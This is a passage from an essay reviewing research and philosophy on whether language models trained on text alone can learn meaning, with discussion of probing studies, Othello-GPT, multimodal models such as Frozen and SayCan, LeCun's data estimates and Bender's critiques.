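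Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander retried six of the published failures on a newer version and got four right answers, one questionable and one wrong. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only failures can detect only improvement. Their own rerun of 80 prompts gave 50% successes, against 45% before. The newer version's answer to the prompt about rain was to buy fresh flour, but its answer to the one about detergent was still to try to rescue the flour underneath. It also got wrong a sum that the older version had got right. Asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three more join, the 2020 version answered seven and the 2022 version answered five. This suggests that a single correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge.

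### How much meaning can text carry?

Transcripts can't settle what text could teach in principle. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned that question into mathematics. Their starting point resembles Michael's unit tests. A learner never observes what any expression stands for, but it may ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, as the line `assert x == y` states in a program. Let ⟦e | κ⟧ be the value of expression e in context κ. The learner can consult an oracle

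ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

It succeeds if it can represent expressions in a way that always lets it compute whether two of them have the same value. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation.

Suppose first that every expression has the same value in every context, as "2 + 3" does in arithmetic. To represent an expression e, the learner can simply go through all possible expressions in a fixed order, querying whether each one equals e, and use the first match. The search always ends because e itself is on the list. "2 + 3" and "4 + 1" get the same representative, and "2 + 2" gets a different one. But each representative is just another expression, so the learner has correctly sorted the synonyms in Harnad's Chinese-Chinese dictionary without connecting any of them to something outside it.

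The result changes when an expression's value can depend on context, as a variable's does. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of such languages for which no single procedure works for all of them. Any procedure must stop after finitely many questions, and the answers would be the same for another language in the family that differs on a question the learner never asked. They conclude that models without grounding appear to be fundamentally limited.

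This supports Bender and Koller on one point, that form does not always determine meaning. It is little evidence about performance, because the theorem's standard is perfect answers about every expression in every language in the family, including languages built to make the learner fail. A model that handled nearly all ordinary English correctly would not contradict the theorem.

An earlier theory held that, because speakers avoid redundancy, the probabilities a perfect language model gives to pairs of sentences should reveal whether one sentence entails the other. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this on real models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* Across many models and collections of sentences, a similar test detected entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted. Text evidently carries information about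 entailment, but people repeat and explain themselves more than the theory assumed.

### Colours, maps and board games

Gwern found colour an encouraging case for text-only models, though it looks like the hardest one. After a user found that GPT-3 could match emoji with plausible colour codes, he remarked that models can apparently learn colour from language "much like blind humans do". The comparison supports the view that a text-only model can do well on colour tasks, since people born blind can learn a good deal about colours from talk. It gives less support to the view that the model's words refer to colours, because a blind person can connect the talk to touch, hearing and a life among objects, all of which GPT-3 lacked.

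Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* They used data in which 51 American English speakers had named 330 colour chips, each with a position in a colour space where distance roughly matches how different two colours look. They compared the distances between colours in that space with the distances between the colour words inside models trained only on text. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, with a better match for warm colours than for cool ones.

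In Michael's version, the octopus learns the arrangement of colours underwater and then needs only a few examples on land. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tested something very similar in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*. They gave models a few examples pairing colour words with numerical colour codes, or direction words with positions in a text grid, and then asked about words missing from the examples. Small models struggled, but the largest GPT-3 could often extend the pattern, for instance from "left" to "right". The codes and grids were themselves text, so a strict defender of the reference claim could remain unconvinced, but the experiment does support Michael's guess that a few examples are enough to learn much more.

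Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of place names through Llama 2, a family of text-only models from Meta, and recorded the models' internal activity. They then trained a probe, a linear regression, to predict each place's latitude and longitude from that activity. With the largest model and places from around the world, the probe accounted for about 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places it had not seen. Similar probes recovered when historical figures died and when works came out. Performance dropped when the researchers kept whole countries out of the probe's training, so part of its accuracy in locating places came from how it was fitted.

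Such a probe shows that information is present in an easily extracted form, but not that the model uses it. It also cannot show that the model's activity refers to Paris, because the researchers made the connection to the globe themselves by supplying the real latitudes and longitudes.

A better way to test whether a model uses information is to change the information and see whether the output changes. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) did this in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in transcripts of the board game Othello. It saw only lists of squares, not the board or the rules. After training on 20 million synthetic games, its top prediction was an illegal move about 0.01% of the time. To check for memorising, they removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. The network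 still made almost no illegal moves in games that began that way.

Their probes could read whether each square was empty, black or white with an error of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for the same network before training. The researchers then altered the network's internal activity until the probe read a different board. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, and the average number of wrong predictions fell from 2.68 to 0.12, which is evidence that the network used its representation of the board to predict moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, by Yuan and Søgaard (2025), extended the work to seven language models and found that all of them recovered the layout of the board.

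The Othello result is the clearest small-scale evidence for Gwern's pretraining thesis, since the network had to reconstruct the board to predict the moves. But Othello is an easy case, because 20 million games cover it thoroughly and the moves completely determine the board, while what people write determines the state of the world much less tightly.

### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict accurately but learn something other than what its makers hoped. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same general kind as GPT on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, which should take very little training if the network had already learned Newton's law of gravity.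 Its force predictions were poor, and when the researchers searched for the formula that best described them, they got a different nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems.

They found something similar in Othello. When they trained their model further on new tasks, it tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. The pretraining thesis should predict this, since only the legal moves matter for predicting the next move. Likewise, a rule of thumb that fits the orbits scores as well at prediction as the law behind them.

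So a model can reach low loss without finding the explanation a physicist would give. Whether it finds that explanation seems to depend partly on its design. *From Kepler to Newton*, by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), revisited the orbit problem with some simple changes. When the network predicted continuous positions and trained on slightly noisy histories, it learnt to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When the researchers also restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole orbit, and quantities corresponding to Newton's forces appeared inside the network.

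Planetary coordinates are also a much poorer record than human writing. The simulated data contain no explanation of gravity, whereas any large collection of text states Newton's law many times. But when Vafa and colleagues gave large language models some of the forces in a simulated system and asked for the rest, the answers did not follow Newton's law either, although the models' training data certainly included it.

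## Adding images and robots, and what remains of the objection

Gwern expected engineers to connect language models to other systems, which would then have an understanding of the world from the start. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he borrows a comparison from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, in which unsupervised learning from raw data is the cake, supervised learning is the frosting, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. GPT-3 persuaded Gwern that unsupervised learning was finally starting to work. If he is right, a text-only model has already learned a good deal about how the world is arranged, and connecting it to a camera should take fairly little extra training.

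### Giving a language model sight

Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) tried something very close to this in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*. They took a 7-billion-parameter language model trained only on web text and froze it, so that later training could not change it. Then they added an image encoder. A language model begins by turning each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The encoder turned each picture into two lists of that length, and the language model received them before the text as if they were two more words.

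The training data were about three million pictures with captions. The language model predicted each caption, and the training program traced the errors back through the frozen model but adjusted only the encoder. The encoder started with random numbers, so it learnt to see purely by finding inputs that led the language model to the right caption. The researchers then tested the system, which they called Frozen, on questions about pictures:

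| Version | Correct, no examples | Correct, four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5% | 38.2% |
| Language model adjusted too | 24.0% | 29.2% |
| Pictures blacked out | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Everything trained from scratch on captions | 0% | 0% |

Adjusting the language model made Frozen perform worse, which Tsimpoukelli and colleagues attributed to having far fewer captions than text. Frozen could also use facts it had learned only from text. The captions had general words like "person" in place of names, but when shown an aeroplane and asked who invented it, Frozen could name the Wright brothers. The researchers picked their best examples from about five attempts. On a test that requires outside knowledge, using a much smaller language model cut Frozen's score from 12.6% to 6.6%.

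So the model got its facts and its habit of answering questions from text, and its connection to pictures from captions. This supports Gwern, but less strongly than it might seem from the table. Frozen gave a language model sight with little extra training, but the sight was poor. Blacking out the pictures lowered its score by only 3 to 5 points, so most of the score came from guessing likely answers. The zero for training from scratch is also weaker evidence than it looks, because captions contain hardly any questions to learn from.

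One test of Frozen roughly parallels the case of Michael's octopus, which comes ashore and needs only a few examples to attach its words to things. The researchers showed Frozen pictures of two kinds of object labelled with nonsense words such as "dax" and "blicket", then asked it to name a new picture. With five pictures of each kind, it was right 58.9% of the time, compared with 45.3% when it could not see the pictures. With five new words to learn at once, it did no better than chance.

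### Giving it hands

A language model asked to help with a spilled drink may recommend a vacuum cleaner to a robot that has none. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, dealt with this by dividing the work. Their system, SayCan, gives the robot a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". The language model rates how likely each description is as the next step of the plan. Another network, called a value function, looks through the robot's camera and estimates how likely each skill is to succeed at that moment. SayCan multiplies the two:

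score(skill) = p(description | instruction) × p(success | current situation, skill).

The robot performs the skill with the highest score, adds the skill's description to the text, and repeats until "done" scores highest. If no apple is in view, "pick up the apple" gets a low score even if it sounds sensible.

Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It chose a correct plan for 84% of them and carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value functions, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%, and for instructions that depended on the robot's current situation, it fell from 64% to 18%. A robot given the same instructions without a language model to break them into steps completed none.

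The language model received no images of the kitchen. It had learnt from text that a spill calls for a sponge, and the value functions indicated whether the robot could pick one up. Some of what they added was information about the kitchen at that moment, such as what was on the counter, which even an experienced chef would need if blindfolded. The 18% is therefore weak evidence that the language model failed to understand "sponge".

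Gwern cites SayCan, a Coke-fetching robot, in "It From Byte", the appendix to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, in a discussion of agency, not meaning. He says the robot uses images to construct its plans. That is true of SayCan as a whole, but the language model inside it doesn't use images.

Later robots put both jobs into one model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. It is built on Gemini 2.0, a multimodal model. The researchers trained it further on several delicate tasks, including folding an origami fox, with between 2,000 and 5,000 demonstrations of each. Its average success rate was 79%, and it packed a lunch box correctly every time. It evidently needed the demonstrations because text and images had not taught it how to fold paper with a particular pair of arms.

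Gwern had forecast such systems in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in 2022. He expected a successor to Gato, a DeepMind model that chatted, played games and controlled a robot arm with a single network, to handle robotics, coding and conversation together. He was less sure that it would generalise well, because a model with so many tasks has to memorise a great deal before general skills begin to help. According to a later note in the essay, which marks this question "Unknown", Google dropped the research to build a rival to ChatGPT. Gwern also predicted no major progress in self-driving cars, because he thought they could not run such large models and needed extreme reliability. These are practical worries about speed and safety, and the essay does not discuss whether a model without a body understands what it reads.

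### Do text and pictures lead to the same place?

Frozen had to learn its connection from captions. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked whether models trained separately on text and on pictures already arrange things alike. They took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, and gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each item they found the k nearest neighbours according to each model, with k = 10, and measured the overlap:

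s = |N_image ∩ N_text| / k.

A score of 1 means that both models pick the same neighbours every time. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models. This is what one would expect from the pretraining thesis, since a lower loss on text went with a more accurate representation of things the model had never seen. But the highest score was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that indicates strong or poor agreement. They attribute the agreement to pictures and text recording the same world. The mathematical version of this explanation assumes that neither record loses anything, which they admit is false, since words do not fully convey a total eclipse and a belief in free speech is hard to photograph.

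*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that text and image models agreed well on broad categories, but not on how to arrange the things within them. Huh and colleagues had used only 1,024 items, so the nearest match to an item was often not very similar to it. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given a photo of a car, the vision model might now find a car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same make of car. The tendency of better language models to agree more with vision models also levelled off among recent ones.

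The most striking evidence for convergence came in November, in Murphy and Brostow's *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026). Each word has a direction inside a language model, and a push along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the word. Murphy and Brostow found a single rotation that approximately turns one model's directions into another's. They then took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the part of a multimodal model that was processing a photo of a dog. The multimodal model reported an elephant, but only in the region of the photo where they had added the direction.

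That model had learnt from captioned pictures, so Murphy and Brostow repeated the test on image classifiers that had not been trained on text. A rotated word raised the score of its class above those of almost all other classes, including for classes they had not used to find the rotation. But I would not conclude too much from the classifiers' independence from language.

People chose and named the 1,000 categories that the classifiers learnt to distinguish, so the result is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' finding that agreement is limited to broad categories. Murphy and Brostow also needed matching words to find each rotation, 1,446 for the elephant and nearly 600 for the classifiers. Text supplied the arrangement, and a short list of pairs was enough to align it with vision.

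### Smells, movements and coffee mugs

People's ratings of words show more precisely what text leaves out. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales measured qualities such as how exciting a word is. Others measured how much people experience something, such as a flower, by smelling it or by moving their torso.

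Xu and colleagues then checked whether a model's ratings were as close to a person's as two people's ratings are to each other. GPT-3.5, which was trained only on text, passed on four of the seven non-sensory scales but on none of the six sensory or five motor ones. GPT-4, which was also trained on images, passed on all seven non-sensory scales, four sensory ones and two motor ones. Models with visual training were closer to people on scales related to vision. However, GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on images, and Gemini, which was also trained on images, passed on no sensory or motor scale.

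The gap may exist partly because models don't use everything they have learned from text. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites work by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's other ratings. Ratings are themselves text, so this training gave the model no new senses. It may have taught the model to use what it had already read about smells and movements, or just how people fill in such scales.

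Models that accept images still make elementary mistakes about them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. That share depends on the mix of questions and doesn't mean that models misread most pictures.

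Other tests show the same weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures on intuitive visual tasks and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring what the picture does not directly show, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed the same 61.8% of the counting questions in all three runs. That figure is from before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra.

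These failures count against the idea that sight is a minor addition once a model has been trained on enough text, because a model can learn from text what steam is and still miss it above a mug. They do not show that models need grounding to understand words, since the models that failed had been trained on pictures.

### LeCun's arithmetic

LeCun thinks that text is simply too small a source. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he put the training data of a large language model at about 10¹³ tokens of 2 bytes each, which a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with some 20 megabytes a second arriving through the optic nerves:

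16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁷ ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes.

By this estimate, the child has seen about 50 times as much data as the model has read. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning had already argued in *AI and the Limits of Language* (2022) that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence.

The obvious reply is that bytes measure a channel's capacity, not how much there is to learn from it. One second of looking at a wall is much like the next, whereas writers leave out most of what readers can guess. LeCun answers that redundancy is useful, because a learner can only predict what has some regularity. That is fair, but it also means we can conclude little from the factor of 50 alone. People born blind are a harder problem for him, because they miss nearly all of those 10¹⁵ bytes and still grow up to reason as well as anyone else. But they do have touch, hearing and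 a body, so their case is stronger evidence against the importance of sight than against the need for any senses at all.

LeCun's argument seems strongest for seeing and moving, where the evidence from coffee mugs and origami supports him, and weakest for abstract thought, where language models have improved fastest. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models that learn from video and other sensory data. He favours a design called JEPA, which predicts an abstract summary of the missing part of its input instead of every pixel or word. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that such models, trained separately on different kinds of data, learn the same representation up to a rotation if the data show the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of it. LeCun and Gwern thus agree that a system should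 learn mostly by predicting raw data, but disagree about which data to use and what to predict.

### Bender since 2020

Bender still holds that meaning can't be learned from form alone. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), she and three colleagues, including Timnit Gebru, described a language model as stitching together sequences of words without reference to meaning. In 2023 she published a new thought experiment, in which the reader has unlimited time in the National Library of Thailand, but no illustrated books and nothing in any language except Thai. She argues that a reader who knows no Thai would never learn what the books mean. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines".

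The library thought experiment improves on the octopus one because the library holds far more text than two castaways' messages. But it still relies on our sense of what a person could do, and nobody could compare billions of sentences the way a training program does. The work on rotations suggests that a reader who had made those comparisons would need only a modest list of translated words to get started. Bender can accept this, because she said in 2020 that a toehold could take a learner a long way.

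She also removed the illustrated books, which fits the concession she and Koller made in 2020 that a system might learn meaning from text linked to pictures. The success of multimodal models such as Frozen, Gemini and GPT-4 therefore doesn't refute their argument that form alone is not enough, because these models all learnt from the kind of data that the two linguists said might help.

Multimodal models count against Brooks's view that an intelligent system needs its own sensors and motors, because a model whose only visual input has been recorded pictures can name what is in a new one. Not all researchers who stress grounding require a body, either. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* points out that theories of grounded cognition allow concepts to be grounded in the situation and the environment as well as in the body.

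Bender and Koller can still object, because they defined meaning by what a speaker intends, and a captioned photo shows what a sentence is about but not why anyone said it. A model could connect "window" to windows and still, on their definition, miss the request in "Open the window!" That matters only if the model also fails to respond to such requests, and current models mostly do respond.

### What makes an internal state refer?

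The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière deny that grounding depends mainly on pictures or bodies. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), they separate five things that people call grounding and argue that the old puzzle concerns only one of them, the connection that makes an internal state refer to something in the world. They draw on theories in which a state refers to a thing if it carries information about that thing and if learning or evolution preserved the state because it carried that information. The second condition makes mistakes possible, because a state whose function is to track something can track it badly.

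By this standard, Othello-GPT represents the board. Training presumably preserved its internal record of the squares because that record helped to predict legal moves. For ordinary language models, Mollo and Millière put more weight on later training from human preferences. This training rewards answers partly for being true, so it gives internal states the function of tracking the world as well as the text. They conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

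Their argument depends on a theory of reference that many philosophers reject. It also has a practical weakness. People who rate answers often prefer what sounds right, so training on their preferences may give a model's internal state the function of tracking what pleases them. Still, the argument is the most direct answer to the claim about reference, and it does not rely on Gwern's behavioural premise.

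In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), David Chalmers defends the more limited conclusion that there could in principle be a pure thinker, a being that thinks but cannot sense, although its range of thoughts would be significantly limited. He rejects the inference that language models cannot think because they have no senses, but he does not argue that they do think. His view fits Xu and colleagues' results fairly well, since text-only models did worst on the subjects where a pure thinker should have the most trouble.

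Harnad, who posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990, still thinks that language models lack the sensorimotor grounding they need. In *Language writ large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT, he tries to explain their success by constraints that language itself has at very large scale. He thus keeps the reference claim but gives up much of the performance claim. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick proposes a stricter test for using grounding to explain human behaviour. She argues that if the concepts of a grounded model and a text-only one show no measurable difference, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters to the explanation. By her test, grounding seems to matter for how people rate smells and movements, and much less for how they rate excitement.
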